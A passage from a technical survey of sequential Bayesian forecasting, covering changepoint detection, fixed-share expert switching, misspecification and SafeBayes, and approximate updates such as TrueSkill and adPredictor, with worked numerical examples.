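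When the parameter never changes, the total loss over $n$ rounds exceeds that of the fixed posterior by at most $(n-1)\ln\frac{1}{1-h}$, because the prior probability of no change is $(1-h)^{n-1}$. For 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 100 nats with $h = 0.01$ and 1 nat with $h = 0.0001$.

### Ten heads, then ten tails

Suppose a coin lands heads ten times, then its bias jumps and it lands tails ten times. All the forecasters in the table start with a uniform prior. The changepoint forecaster uses $h = 0.1$, and the forecaster in the last row knows when the jump happens and restarts from the prior at that point.

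| Forecaster | Loss on the heads (nats) | Loss on the tails (nats) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed posterior | 2.40 | 12.77 | 15.17 |
| Forgetting, $\lambda = 0.9$ | 2.60 | 9.11 | 11.71 |
| Forgetting, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 3.49 | 4.73 | 8.22 |
| Changepoint detection | 2.95 | 5.00 | 7.94 |
| Restart at the jump | 2.40 | 2.40 | 4.80 |

The fixed posterior does worse than someone who always says ½, whose loss is 13.86 nats. The probabilities given to tails show how slowly it learns:

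| Tails seen so far | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed posterior | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Forgetting, $\lambda = 0.9$ | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Changepoint detection | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

After one tail, the changepoint forecaster gives a probability of 0.32 that the current run began after the last head. That probability rises to 0.61 after two tails and 0.75 after three. Because this forecaster allows for a change at any time, its loss on the heads is 0.55 nats higher than the fixed posterior's.

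Forgetting with $\lambda = 0.5$ comes close to changepoint detection here, but only because the stream is so simple. Its memory is two tosses, which is enough when every toss in a run is the same. On a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, every tail would move its prediction too far. Changepoint detection also has an easy test here, because the jump is so clear and the hazard matches the length of the runs.

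### Switching between predictors

The third remedy changes the benchmark for regret, which so far has been a single expert used for the whole stream. In *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently*, Koolen and de Rooij (2008) point out that an ordinary Bayesian mixture has the drawback of never beating its best single expert. If one expert predicts well in winter and another in summer, the mixture does no better than whichever is best over the whole year.

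A more demanding comparator splits the stream into segments and uses the best expert for each, with the segments and experts chosen in hindsight. Frans Willems studied this problem for log loss in 1996. Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth's 1998 paper gave a method for a wide range of losses, as *Score-based change point detection via tracking the best of infinitely many experts* (2024) recounts.

Their *fixed-share* rule adds one step to exponential weights. After updating the weights on the outcome, the forecaster takes a share $\alpha$ from every expert and divides it equally among all $N$:

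$$w_i \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,w_i + \frac{\alpha}{N} .$$

No weight can then fall below $\alpha/N$, so the weight of an expert that has done badly for a long time can recover quickly. Each round takes time proportional to the number of experts, as with ordinary exponential weights.

The sharing step follows from Bayes's rule with a prior on when changes happen. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (Koolen and de Rooij, 2013) describes this prior as a distribution over sequences of experts. The first expert is drawn at random. Before each later round, the current expert stays with probability $1-\alpha$, and otherwise there is a new draw from all $N$. The times between draws then have a geometric distribution with mean $1/\alpha$.

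There are $N^n$ possible sequences of experts over $n$ rounds, but the forecaster needs only $N$ weights, one for each expert that might be current, because the next expert depends only on the current one. Expert $i$ is current in the next round if it already was and no draw took place, which has probability $(1-\alpha)w_i$, or if a new draw picked it, which has probability $\alpha/N$. The fixed-share rule sets the expert's next weight to the sum of these two probabilities.

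The prior also gives the regret bound. Take any sequence of experts that switches $k$ times. Its prior probability is at least

$$N^{-(k+1)}\,\alpha^{k}\,(1-\alpha)^{n-1-k},$$

since the prior must pick the right expert $k+1$ times, draw again at $k$ places and not draw at the others. As with a single expert, the regret is at most minus the logarithm of the prior probability:

$$\text{regret} \le (k+1)\ln N + k\ln\frac1\alpha + (n-1-k)\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha} .$$

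With the best choice, $\alpha = k/(n-1)$, the last two terms add up to at most $k\ln\frac{n-1}{k} + k$. Each switch therefore adds about $\ln N$ nats to the bound for identifying the new expert and $\ln(n/k) + 1$ for identifying the time.

Choosing $\alpha$ in advance is the difficulty, since the penalty for a wrong value grows in proportion to the length of the stream. Koolen and de Rooij discuss methods that learn the rate from the data and others that lower it over time. One simple schedule sets the probability of a new draw before round $t$ to $1/t$. The prior probability of no draw in $n$ rounds is then exactly $1/n$, and the regret is at most $(k+1)(\ln N + \ln n)$ for every $k$. For 10 experts and 10,000 rounds, the bounds in nats are:

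| Probability of a new draw | No switches | Five switches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary Bayes) | 2.3 | grows in proportion to $n$ |
| 0.01 | 103 | 137 |
| 0.0005 (best for five switches) | 7.3 | 57 |
| $1/t$ before round $t$ | 11.5 | 69 |

With five switches, the decreasing rate adds 12 nats more to the forecaster's loss than the best constant rate does, but the forecaster doesn't have to know the number of switches in advance. If one expert is right throughout, the decreasing rate adds 11.5 nats, or about 0.001 per round.

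If the experts are fixed parameter values, fixed share and changepoint detection compute the same forecasts. Both assume that the parameter keeps its value with probability $1-\alpha$ and otherwise takes a new one from the prior. *Active multi-fidelity Bayesian online changepoint detection* (2021) notes that the run-length recursion is essentially the standard algorithm for *hidden Markov models*, in which an unseen state changes at random and affects the observations. Fixed share is the same algorithm with the current expert as the state. It stores $N$ weights, while the run-length version stores one for every past round. But the run-length version also works when the parameter has infinitely many possible values, and it estimates when the last change happened.

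In the two-bias coin example, ordinary Bayesian updating between biases of 0.2 and 0.8 loses 18.33 nats on ten heads followed by ten tails. After the heads, its odds in favor of 0.8 are more than a million to one, and it takes all ten tails to bring them back to even. Fixed share with $\alpha = 0.1$ gives more weight to 0.2 than to 0.8 after only two tails, and loses 8.52 nats in total. The expert sequence that switches at the jump loses 4.46 nats, so the regret is 4.05 nats, within the bound of 5.59.

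Drawing the new expert at random from all $N$ wastes probability on large jumps if changes are small. When the experts are values of one parameter, Koolen and de Rooij also give priors that make switches to nearby values more likely, which brings the model closer to gradual drift.

### The BONE framework

By the 2020s there were dozens of methods for changing streams, from several fields that seldom compared results. Duran-Martin, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues (2024), in *A unifying framework for generalised Bayesian online learning in non-stationary environments*, show that many of them differ in only five choices. The framework's name, BONE, comes from the title. Three of the choices concern the model:

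- a model of the observations, such as a linear regression or a neural network, with a likelihood or another loss;
- an *auxiliary variable* that keeps track of change, such as the run length;
- a rule that turns past beliefs and the auxiliary variable into the prior for the next observation.

The other two concern computation:

- a way to update the parameters for a given value of the auxiliary variable, exactly or approximately;
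- a way to weight the possible values of the auxiliary variable, by Bayes's rule or something simpler.

A Kalman filter has no auxiliary variable and forms the next prior by widening the last posterior. In Adams and MacKay's method, the auxiliary variable is the run length, and the next prior is either the current run's posterior or the original prior. The choice of variable largely determines how much computation a method needs. The number of possible run lengths grows by one each round, but if the variable records whether each past round had a change, its number of possible values doubles each round.

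Most of the older methods assume either sudden changes or gradual ones. Duran-Martin and colleagues use the framework to build one for both. It keeps a single run length and computes the probability $\nu$ that the run is continuing, given the new observation. If $\nu$ is below a threshold, the belief goes back to the original prior. Otherwise it moves part of the way back: if the belief has mean $m$ and variance $v$ and the original prior has mean $m_0$ and variance $v_0$, the new values are

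$$\nu m + (1-\nu)m_0 \quad\text{and}\quad \nu^2 v + (1-\nu^2)v_0 .$$

The forecaster updates on the observation only after that. In the earlier example, the prior is $N(0,4)$, the noise variance is 1 and the current belief is $N(1.6, 0.8)$. If the next observation is 6 and the prior chance of a change is 10%, $\nu$ is 0.72. With a threshold of ½, the belief widens to $N(1.15, 2.35)$, and the update then moves its mean to 4.55. The ordinary update would give a mean of 3.56, and updating after a full reset would give 4.8.

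In the largest experiment, a neural network with two hidden layers of four units each predicted electricity use an hour ahead from the weather, with 31,912 observations from March 2017 to November 2020. Duran-Martin and colleagues tuned four methods on the first 300 observations: their new one, full resets with a single run length, random-walk drift, and a method of Michalis Titsias and colleagues that moves the belief back toward the prior by an amount learned from the data. The new method had the lowest average absolute error over the whole period.

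When Covid lockdowns began around March 7, 2020, the daily cycle in electricity use largely disappeared. The new method and random-walk drift adapted fastest. The method with full resets had been resetting about twice a day, but then it stopped and its run length kept growing, probably because the changes were too gradual to trigger a reset.

Three smaller experiments used simulated data:

- In a yes-or-no classification task, the two coefficients rotated steadily through a full circle every 72 rounds, for 720 rounds. The new method made the fewest errors. Full resets did better with more run lengths but never caught up.
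- In a second classification task, the coefficients drifted slowly and had a 1% chance of jumping each round. Full resets with one run length did worst, and the other three methods were about equal. With more than three run lengths, however, full resets made fewer errors than the new method.
- In a choice among ten slot machines whose payoff probabilities drifted at random, over 10,000 rounds and 100 simulations, the results resembled those of the rotating task.

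The second task matters most for judging Adams and MacKay's method. Most of the comparisons allowed it only one run length, removing the mixture over run lengths that makes it work. The results favor the new method when memory is limited or change is gradual, but they do not show that the new method beats the full recursion on sudden jumps. The experiments also measured the error of point predictions, not log loss, so they provide little evidence about whether the forecast probabilities were good.

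Even the full recursion is known to treat outliers as changes when its model assumes normal noise. In another experiment, the data came from curves whose coefficients had a 1% chance of jumping each round, with noise that occasionally produced extreme values. The model assumed normal noise, so these values kept triggering resets. Before the first real change, at about round 100, it did worse than a forecaster that assumed nothing ever changes. Giving extreme observations less weight in the likelihood reduced the false resets and led to the lowest error of the three.

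A method can predict well without detecting changes correctly. In 100 simulations of curves made of connected pieces, a changepoint method designed for such curves found about the right number of changes. The new method found far fewer but had the lowest prediction error. A forecaster can follow a small change by adjusting gradually, without deciding that a change has occurred.

Duran-Martin's *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025) develops the framework further and tests how much drift to assume. On 300 observations from a curve with jumping coefficients, a Kalman filter that assumed almost no drift adapted slowly, and one that assumed a lot of drift overreacted to noise. Assuming some drift can help even when the source is constant. In a classification task with a small neural network, the version without drift reached about 100% accuracy and stayed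 there for about 200 rounds before deteriorating, which Duran-Martin attributes to numerical instability. Adding 0.00001 to each parameter's variance every round kept the accuracy near 100%.

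## When no parameter value fits the data, 2004–2017

Methods for changing streams still assume that some parameter value describes the source at any one time. A model is *misspecified* if no value does. The two-bias coin model is misspecified when the tosses come from a fair coin, because it includes only biases of 0.2 and 0.8.

Each toss then moves the log odds in favor of 0.8 up or down by ln 4 with equal probability, so they wander at random and never settle. After 1,000 tosses, there is a 92% chance that the forecaster is more than 99% sure of one of the two biases, although both are equally wrong. The average losses are:

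| Forecaster | Loss over 1,000 fair tosses (nats) |
|---|---|
| One of the two biases, chosen in advance | 916.3 |
| The better of the two, chosen in hindsight | 898.8 |
| Bayesian | 899.5 |
| Always ½ | 693.1 |

As with the alternating heads and tails earlier, small regret does not mean good predictions. The Bayesian forecaster's regret is at most ln 2, but always forecasting ½ would lose 206 nats less. The Bayesian forecaster could have matched this by keeping half the weight on each bias, which gives a forecast of exactly ½. It starts with those weights, but the first toss changes them, because Bayes's rule weights each value by how well it predicts on its own, regardless of how well the mixture predicts.

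Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, use this coin to introduce more harmful failures. If the coin's true bias is 0.6, the posterior concentrates on 0.8, the better of the two values, but slowly. After 50 tosses, the chance that heads do not outnumber tails is about 10%, compared with about two in a million if the bias is 0.8. Allowing every bias from 0.2 to 0.8 solves the problem for the coin, but in general a wider range of parameter values is not enough. To learn as fast as with a correct model, the forecaster would need a model that contains every mixture of its distributions. For regression with normal noise, that means allowing any mixture of normal curves as the noise, which is impractical.

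Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, calculate how quickly the posterior becomes falsely certain when a coin is fair but the model allows only 0.4 or 0.6 as the probability of heads. The posterior probability of 0.4 lies between 1% and 99% in 27% of datasets with 1,000 tosses, but in only 0.9% of those with a million. If 0.4 is replaced with 0.42, which is closer to the truth than 0.6, the posterior probability of 0.6 is still more than 99% in 15% of datasets with 1,000 tosses.

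Yang and Zhu suspect this is a major reason biologists get implausibly high probabilities for evolutionary trees. The first Bayesian analysis of such trees gave one tree of five ape species a probability of 0.9999, and most estimates for groups of related species are now 100%. Yet different evolutionary models sometimes give conflicting trees for the same data.

### Plug-in predictors lose their usual rate

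The Bayesian forecaster at least keeps a small regret when the model is wrong. Plug-in predictors can lose even that. Grünwald and de Rooij (2005), in *Asymptotic Log-loss of Prequential Maximum Likelihood Codes*, studied models with one parameter, such as the Poisson model of counts, and measured the expected extra loss compared with the best parameter value. For a plug-in predictor that uses a smoothed average of the past data, it is

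$$\frac12\,\frac{V_{\text{source}}}{V_{\text{model}}}\,\ln n + O(1),$$

where $V_{\text{source}}$ is the variance of the observations and $V_{\text{model}}$ is the variance that the model assigns to them at the best parameter value. The Bayesian forecaster's extra loss is $\tfrac12\ln n$ whatever the ratio, under mild conditions.

Estimating a mean shows where the ratio comes from. After $i$ observations, the average has an expected squared error of $V_{\text{source}}/i$. An error of $\delta$ in the mean adds about $\delta^2/(2V_{\text{model}})$ to the expected loss on the next observation. Summing over the rounds gives the formula, because $1 + \tfrac12 + \cdots + \tfrac1n$ grows like $\ln n$.

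A Poisson distribution with mean 4 also has variance 4. If the counts have mean 4 but variance 12, the plug-in predictor's extra loss after 10,000 observations is about 13.8 nats, against 4.6 for the Bayesian forecaster, leaving out constants. A variance below 4 reduces the plug-in predictor's extra loss. If every count is 4, its estimate is right after the first observation, and its extra loss stops growing. For independent coin tosses, the ratio of the actual variance to the model's is always 1, because some bias always describes them.

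A better estimate does not solve the problem. Grünwald and Kotłowski (2010), in *Prequential Plug-In Codes that Achieve Optimal Redundancy Rates*, prove that for nearly every common one-parameter model except the coin, there are sources on which any predictor that always picks a member of the model has a constant above ½. They do find a repair just outside the model. If $\hat\mu$ is the estimated mean after $n$ observations and $V$ is the model's variance at $\hat\mu$, their predictor uses

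$$p(x\mid\hat\mu)\;\frac{1 + (x-\hat\mu)^2/(2nV)}{1 + 1/(2n)} .$$

This adjustment moves a little probability from the center to the tails, much as a Bayesian forecaster for a normal mean widens the variance. After ten counts with an average of 4, it lowers the probability that the next count is 4 by 5% and raises the probability that it is 10 by 38%. If the source varies more than the model expects, the better forecasts of extreme values reduce the extra loss by $\tfrac12(V_{\text{source}}/V_{\text{model}} - 1)\ln n$ nats, to $\tfrac12\ln n$.

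In *Following the Flattened Leader*, Kotłowski, Grünwald and de Rooij extend the repair to $k$ parameters. They prove that its regret is $(k/2)\ln n + O(1)$ on individual streams of bounded observations, as long as the best parameter value stays away from the edge of its range. In their simulations, the repair also greatly improved model selection based on total log loss.

### A posterior that never finds the best value

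When the model is wrong, the posterior can at best concentrate on the parameter value with the lowest expected log loss. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, prove that it does if the prior puts enough weight near that value and the model is not too large in a certain sense. Grünwald and Langford (2004), in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, show that it can fail to do so however much data it receives.

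A forecaster predicts yes-or-no labels with an infinite list of classifiers. One good classifier is wrong on a random 20% of examples. All the others are bad. They are always right on easy examples and guess independently on hard ones, so if 70% of examples are hard, each is wrong 35% of the time. The model is wrong because it assumes that a classifier is equally likely to err on every example.

After 10,000 examples, about 7,000 of them hard, a given bad classifier has guessed all the hard ones correctly with probability about $2^{-7000}$. But the list is infinite, so one of roughly the first $2^{7000}$ bad classifiers has a perfect record. Under a prior that falls about as slowly as possible, nearly in proportion to $1/k$ for classifier number $k$, this classifier's low prior weight gives it a penalty of about 7,000 bits. The good classifier has made about 2,000 mistakes, which give it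 a log loss of 7,219 bits. The bad classifier therefore leads by some 200 bits, and the lead grows with more data. It then errs on 35% of new examples, and another bad classifier with a perfect record replaces it.

If the best classifier errs 20% of the time, the construction can keep the Bayesian forecaster's error rate at any level up to about 36%. Grünwald and Langford also prove an upper limit on this error rate. When the forecaster makes a mistake, it has given the correct label a probability of at most ½, which adds at least one bit to its total loss. That total can't be much more than the best classifier's, so the number of mistakes is limited. If the best classifier errs 5% of the time, the Bayesian forecaster errs at most 29% of the time in the long run.

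### Linear regression with unequal noise

Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in the published version of their paper, found similar trouble in ordinary linear regression, which is more widely used than models with infinitely many random classifiers. The 50 inputs were independent standard normal variables, and the outcome was 0.1 times the sum of the first four plus normal noise. In the correct-model experiment, the noise variance was always 1/40. In the wrong-model experiment, about half the observations, chosen by independent fair coin flips, had all inputs and the outcome set to exactly zero. The rest had noise variance 1/20, so the average noise variance was 1/40 in both experiments.

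The forecaster averaged over models that used the first k inputs, for k from 0 to 50, with standard priors. Each model assumed that the noise variance was the same for every data point. In both experiments, the best parameter value consisted of the four true coefficients and a variance of 1/40. The zero points lie exactly on the true regression line, so they look harmless.

On average over 30 runs, Bayesian updating did very well when the model was correct. When the model was wrong, the posterior favored models with far too many inputs. Up to about 100 observations, the squared error of its predictions was about three times that of the best parameter value. The predictions were also overconfident, with larger errors than the posterior implied. Performance eventually recovered, but this took much longer with 100 inputs than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen infer that with infinitely many inputs,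 performance might never recover, though an experiment can't prove this.

They call their data "evilly chosen". The effect was weaker but still present when the easy points had a little noise. They also cite preliminary work in which Rianne de Heide found the effect in real data on daily temperatures in Seattle and air pollution in London.

### Good log loss, poor predictions

For any single parameter value in this regression, the expected log loss is

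$$\frac{\text{expected squared error}}{2\sigma^2} + \frac12\ln(2\pi\sigma^2).$$

At a given $\sigma^2$, a lower log loss therefore means a lower squared error. The Bayesian forecaster's log loss was excellent. A bound that goes back to Andrew Barron guarantees that its expected total log loss is at most slightly above that of the best parameter value, even if the model is wrong.

The formula does not apply to the Bayesian forecast, because an average of many regressions is not itself one of them. The forecast's variance is roughly $\sigma^2(1 + x^\top V x)$, as in recursive least squares. A model with too many inputs fits the noise, so its estimate of $\sigma^2$ is too small, while its coefficients remain very uncertain. That uncertainty has little effect when all inputs are zero, so the forecast is narrow there and wide elsewhere. The average can therefore match the unequal noise in the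 data, which no single parameter value can do. If the variance at the zero points is a tenth of 1/40, the log loss at each of them is $\tfrac12\ln 10 = 1.15$ nats lower than with a variance of 1/40. These reductions can offset the loss from poor forecasts of the mean at the other points.

Grünwald and van Ommen call it *hypercompression* when the Bayesian forecaster's total log loss falls below that of the best parameter value for the source. The parameter value that fits the observed data best in hindsight still has a total loss no higher than the forecaster's. In one run, the forecaster's loss was more than 30 nats below that of the best value for the source after about 90 observations. If the model and prior were correct, the chance of such a gap would be less than $e^{-30}$, or about one in ten trillion, so a large gap is a sign that the model is wrong.

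### The Gibbs posterior

One response is to learn more slowly. A *Gibbs posterior* replaces the likelihood with a function of the loss:

$$\pi_n(\theta) \propto \pi_0(\theta)\,\exp\Big(-\eta\sum_{t=1}^n \ell_t(\theta)\Big),$$

where $\ell_t(\theta)$ is the loss of parameter value $\theta$ on observation $t$ and $\eta$ is the learning rate. These are the exponential weights of the expert methods. With log loss, the formula raises every likelihood to the power $\eta$, whereas forgetting does this only to old observations. Ordinary updating has $\eta = 1$, and at $\eta = 0$ the forecaster never learns.

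The loss does not have to come from a probability model. With absolute error, for example, the posterior can concentrate on the best predictor of the median, whereas normal regression estimates the mean, which may be quite different.

The two-bias coin shows how a smaller $\eta$ helps. Suppose the source has bias 0.6, so that 0.8 is a better value than 0.2. Each toss multiplies or divides the odds by $4^\eta$, and at $\eta = 0.292$ this factor is 1.5, or 0.6/0.4. The odds then change as if the forecaster were comparing biases of 0.6 and 0.4, one of which is true. The probability that tails ever leads by four is 0.2. Such a lead brings the odds to 256 to 1 in favor of the worse value when $\eta = 1$, but only to 5 to 1 when $\eta = 0.292$, which is appropriate for an event with that probability.

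Grünwald and van Ommen give the general condition. If $\tilde\theta$ is the best value, $\eta$ is small enough when

$$E_{\text{source}}\left[\left(\frac{p(x\mid\theta)}{p(x\mid\tilde\theta)}\right)^{\eta}\,\right] \le 1 \quad\text{for every } \theta .$$

The Gibbs posterior is then the ordinary posterior of a different model, with the true source in place of $\tilde\theta$. The usual theorems for correct models apply, and the posterior concentrates on $\tilde\theta$ if the prior gives enough weight to its neighborhood. An $\eta$ smaller than necessary slows learning by a constant factor. For the coin with a fair source, no positive $\eta$ satisfies the condition, because neither bias is better.

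### SafeBayes

The right $\eta$ depends on the unknown source. Total log loss, the obvious criterion for choosing it, rewards hypercompression and leads to values near 1. In regression with normal priors, $1/\eta$ acts as the penalty in ridge regression. Grünwald and van Ommen found that setting this penalty by marginal likelihood, a standard and often very good method, failed badly on their data, where the model was wrong.

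Grünwald (2012), in *The Safe Bayesian*, proposed a different score. Instead of the log loss of the average forecast, *SafeBayes* uses the average log loss of the individual parameter values:

$$\sum_{t=1}^n E_{\theta\sim\pi_{t-1}}\big[-\log p(x_t\mid\theta)\big].$$

If a forecaster draws one parameter value from the current posterior each round and forecasts with it, the expected loss is the posterior average of the values' individual losses. For a posterior split evenly between biases of 0.2 and 0.8, this is 0.916 nats on a fair toss, while the average forecast loses 0.693. Under this measure, a mixture of bad values can no longer score well just because their average forecast is good.

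The method runs through the stream once for each candidate $\eta$, scoring each observation before updating on it, and keeps the $\eta$ with the lowest total score. Grünwald and van Ommen tried 25 values from 1 down to 1/256. A second version scores the forecast made with the posterior mean of the parameters.

Both versions were almost as good as ordinary updating when the model was correct and far better when it was wrong. In the wrong-model experiment, they needed about twice as much data as with a correct model, which is reasonable because half the points contained almost no information. The second version usually had the lower squared error, but its estimates of that error were too high, and the first version's estimates were more accurate.

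In a further test with all 50 inputs always included, SafeBayes beat ordinary updating even though the model was correct, because the true coefficients were much smaller than typical draws from the prior. When Grünwald and van Ommen drew the coefficients from the prior instead, ordinary updating did at least as well as SafeBayes.

### Objections and other ways to choose the rate

Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge in the supplement to their 2017 paper that a forecaster who cares only about log loss, as in data compression, has no reason to change $\eta$. If only squared error matters, simpler methods are also enough, since choosing $\eta$ by cross-validation with squared error worked well on the same data. The case for SafeBayes is strongest when someone wants both good predictions and a reliable estimate of their error.

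Many statisticians would rather fix the model than lower $\eta$. Here, letting the noise variance depend on the inputs would correct the wrong assumption, which a smaller $\eta$ leaves in place. Grünwald and van Ommen agree that fixing the model is better when the aim is to understand the data, and they suggest treating a low $\eta$ as a sign that the model needs work. They defend SafeBayes for cases like spam filtering, where everyone knows the model is wrong but some parameter value predicts well enough.

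The method also has technical weaknesses. Its result depends on the order of the data, even when that order is arbitrary and would not affect ordinary updating. The 2012 proof that it finds the best value requires a limit on how much the likelihoods of any two parameter values can differ, which normal regression violates. The proof also applies only to an average of all the posteriors so far, not to the latest one. De Heide, Kirichenko and colleagues partly addressed these limits in *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression* (2019), which shows that for generalized linear models, including linear and logistic regression, the posterior concentrates on the best value for suitable $\eta$ even if the noise is badly misspecified, provided that extreme outcomes are exponentially rare.

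Wouter Koolen and Tim van Erven's SQUINT, an alternative to SafeBayes designed for combining experts, averages over $\eta$ instead of picking one value. This works only because SQUINT also modifies the likelihood. Other methods are designed for *coverage*, meaning that a 95% posterior region should contain the best parameter value in 95% of datasets. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) evaluates SafeBayes and related methods on coverage, although SafeBayes was not designed for it. Nicholas Syring and Ryan Martin choose $\eta$ to achieve coverage, with encouraging results in their experiments. But their method assumes that the posterior concentrates on the best value for every fixed $\eta$, and the regression experiment suggests that this can fail at $\eta = 1$.

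## Approximate updates for large models, 2006–2026

SafeBayes and the regret bounds for Bayesian forecasters assume that the forecaster can compute the posterior, which is impossible for most models. The posterior of a logistic regression has no closed form, and its shape depends on every observation so far. Gaussian process regression has a closed-form posterior, but the work per update grows with the square of the number of observations. A small neural network with 57,722 parameters would need a covariance matrix of 3.3 billion entries even if its posterior were normal.

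Forecasters replace the posterior with a simpler distribution, usually a normal one. A statistician with a fixed dataset can do this once, at the end, but an online forecaster does it after every observation, then uses the result to make the next forecast and as the next prior. An error in the approximation can therefore make the next forecast and every later update less accurate.

### How small errors build up

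Suppose each outcome is the sum of two unknown weights plus noise with variance 1, and each weight has the prior $N(0, 1)$. After 100 observations the forecaster knows the sum well but knows almost nothing about how it divides between the weights. The exact posterior gives each weight a variance of 0.50, with a strong negative correlation between the two, since a larger first weight would mean a smaller second one.

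A forecaster can't store all the correlations between millions of weights, so it might keep only the mean and variance of each weight. Dropping the correlations once, after all 100 observations, gives the correct variance of 0.50. Dropping them after every observation gives 0.010, because the next observation then counts as fresh evidence about each weight separately.

The forecasts of the sum remain reasonable, so the problem can go unnoticed. But if the first weight later appears alone, the exact forecaster corrects its mean by 33% of the first error, while the approximate one corrects it by only 1%.

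### Projecting onto a normal distribution

*Assumed density filtering* applies Bayes's rule exactly to one observation and then simplifies the result:

1. Start with a normal belief.
2. Multiply it by the likelihood of the new observation. The result is usually not normal.
3. Compute the mean and variance of the result, and keep the normal distribution that has the same two values.

The last step is called *moment matching*. Among all normal distributions $q$, it picks the one with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(\text{exact}\,\|\,q)$.

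*Probit regression* is a convenient case because both moments have formulas. In its simplest form, a coin lands heads with probability $\Phi(\theta)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Let the belief be $N(\mu, \sigma^2)$, let $y$ be 1 for heads and $-1$ for tails, and write $c^2 = 1 + \sigma^2$. The forecast probability of outcome $y$ is $\Phi(t)$ with $t = y\mu/c$, and the update is

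$$\mu' = \mu + y\,\frac{\sigma^2}{c}\,v, \qquad \sigma'^2 = \sigma^2\left(1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{c^2}\,v(v+t)\right), \qquad v = \frac{\phi(t)}{\Phi(t)},$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density. The factor $v$ is large when the outcome was unlikely, so surprises move the mean further. This differs from the Kalman filter in one useful way: the new variance depends on the outcome.

If the prior is $N(0,1)$, the probability of heads $\Phi(\theta)$ is uniform between 0 and 1, so the exact forecasts follow Laplace's rule of succession. That makes the error easy to see:

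| Heads in a row so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact forecast for heads | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.800 |
| Assumed density filtering | 0.5 | 0.668 | 0.754 | 0.804 |

The approximation is good here, but the order of the tosses now matters. The forecast probability of another head is 0.599 after heads, heads, tails and 0.609 after tails, heads, heads, while the exact forecast is 0.6 in both cases. The total log loss no longer corresponds to a marginal likelihood, because no prior on the coin's bias gives forecasts that depend on the order.

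### TrueSkill

Microsoft used assumed density filtering to rate players on its online gaming service, Xbox Live. Herbrich, Minka and Graepel's *TrueSkill* describes each player's skill with a normal distribution, whereas the older Elo system, from chess, uses a single number. The distribution starts with mean 25 and standard deviation 8.33. A player's performance in a game is their skill plus normal noise with standard deviation 4.17, and a team's performance is the sum of its members'. The player or team with the higher performance wins. The model also assumes that skill drifts slightly between games, which keeps the uncertainty from shrinking to zero.

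If two newcomers, Alice and Bob, play a game that cannot end in a draw and Alice wins, moment matching raises her mean to 29.2, lowers Bob's to 20.8 and reduces both standard deviations to 7.2. If Bob had been an established player with mean 25 and standard deviation 1, Alice would have gained 5.4 points and Bob would have lost 0.08. Elo's basic update changes both players' ratings by the same amount.

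TrueSkill doesn't store correlations between players. After Alice's first win, the exact probability that she wins a rematch is 79.5%, ignoring drift. TrueSkill gives 76.3%. A normal approximation that keeps the correlation gives 79.6%, so most of the gap comes from leaving it out.

With more than two players or teams, the calculation goes back and forth between neighboring ranks until the approximations agree. Microsoft Research gives an example with eight newcomers. The winner's mean rises to 36.8 and the standard deviation falls to 5.7. The standard deviation falls further, to 4.9, for the players in fourth and fifth place, because they have both beaten and lost to several others, whereas the winner lost to no one and could be much better than 36.8.

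Herbrich and colleagues compared TrueSkill with Elo on thousands of games from the test version of Halo 2. The first two columns of results show how often each system predicted the wrong order of two teams. For the last two, each system picked the 20% of games it considered most even, and the other system had to predict them:

| Type of game | Elo, all games | TrueSkill, all games | Elo, on TrueSkill's picks | TrueSkill, on Elo's picks |
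|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 players, each alone | 32.1% | 30.8% | 38.3% | 35.6% |
| 4 against 4 | 34.9% | 35.2% | 42.6% | 37.2% |
| 1 against 1 | 33.2% | 32.4% | 40.6% | 30.8% |
| 8 against 8 | 39.5% | 38.2% | 44.1% | 29.9% |

Over all games the differences are small, and Elo did slightly better with teams of four. Most of those games were capture-the-flag, where adding up players' skills may model a team poorly. TrueSkill's advantage is much larger in the last two columns, but there the two systems were predicting different games. Elo selected games by the difference in ratings alone, so two newcomers with equal ratings counted as evenly matched. TrueSkill's measure of match quality, which has a maximum of 1, is only 0.45 for two newcomers with equal means. The comparison therefore supports TrueSkill for matchmaking more than for prediction in general. It also counts wrongly predicted orderings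 instead of scoring the predicted probabilities.

TrueSkill's calculation took at most twice as long as Elo's. Xbox Live adopted TrueSkill and used it to process hundreds of thousands of games a day. Microsoft Research lists games that used it, from Halo 3 to Forza Motorsport 7. A successor, TrueSkill 2, also uses individual scores and learns a new player's skill much faster.

### adPredictor

Microsoft's search engine Bing used a similar update to predict whether people would click on an ad. *Web-Scale Bayesian Click-Through Rate Prediction for Sponsored Search Advertising* (Graepel, Quiñonero Candela and colleagues, 2010) describes the system, adPredictor. It is a probit regression with a separate weight for each value of each feature, such as the identity of the ad, its position on the page or the words in the search. Some features have about 100 million possible values, but only a few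 dozen weights are active for any one ad display.

The forecast for a click adds up the means and variances of the active weights:

$$P(\text{click}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\sum_i \mu_i}{\sqrt{\beta^2 + \sum_i \sigma_i^2}}\right),$$

where $\beta^2$ is the variance of the noise. After the outcome, each active weight moves in proportion to its own variance. A weight for a new ad therefore changes quickly, and one for a common page position barely moves, without anyone having to set a learning rate.

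Bing needed accurate probabilities as well as a good ranking, because it ordered ads by bid times click probability. *Click Prediction with adPredictor at Microsoft Advertising* (Quiñonero Candela, Graepel and colleagues, 2016) gives a simplified example. An ad with a \$1 bid and a 10% click probability is worth 10 cents per display, so it ranks above an ad with a \$2 bid and a 4% click probability, which is worth 8 cents. The first advertiser then pays just enough per click to keep its place, which is 8 cents divided by 10%, or 80 cents. If the system overestimated the first ad's click probability, that advertiser would pay too little.

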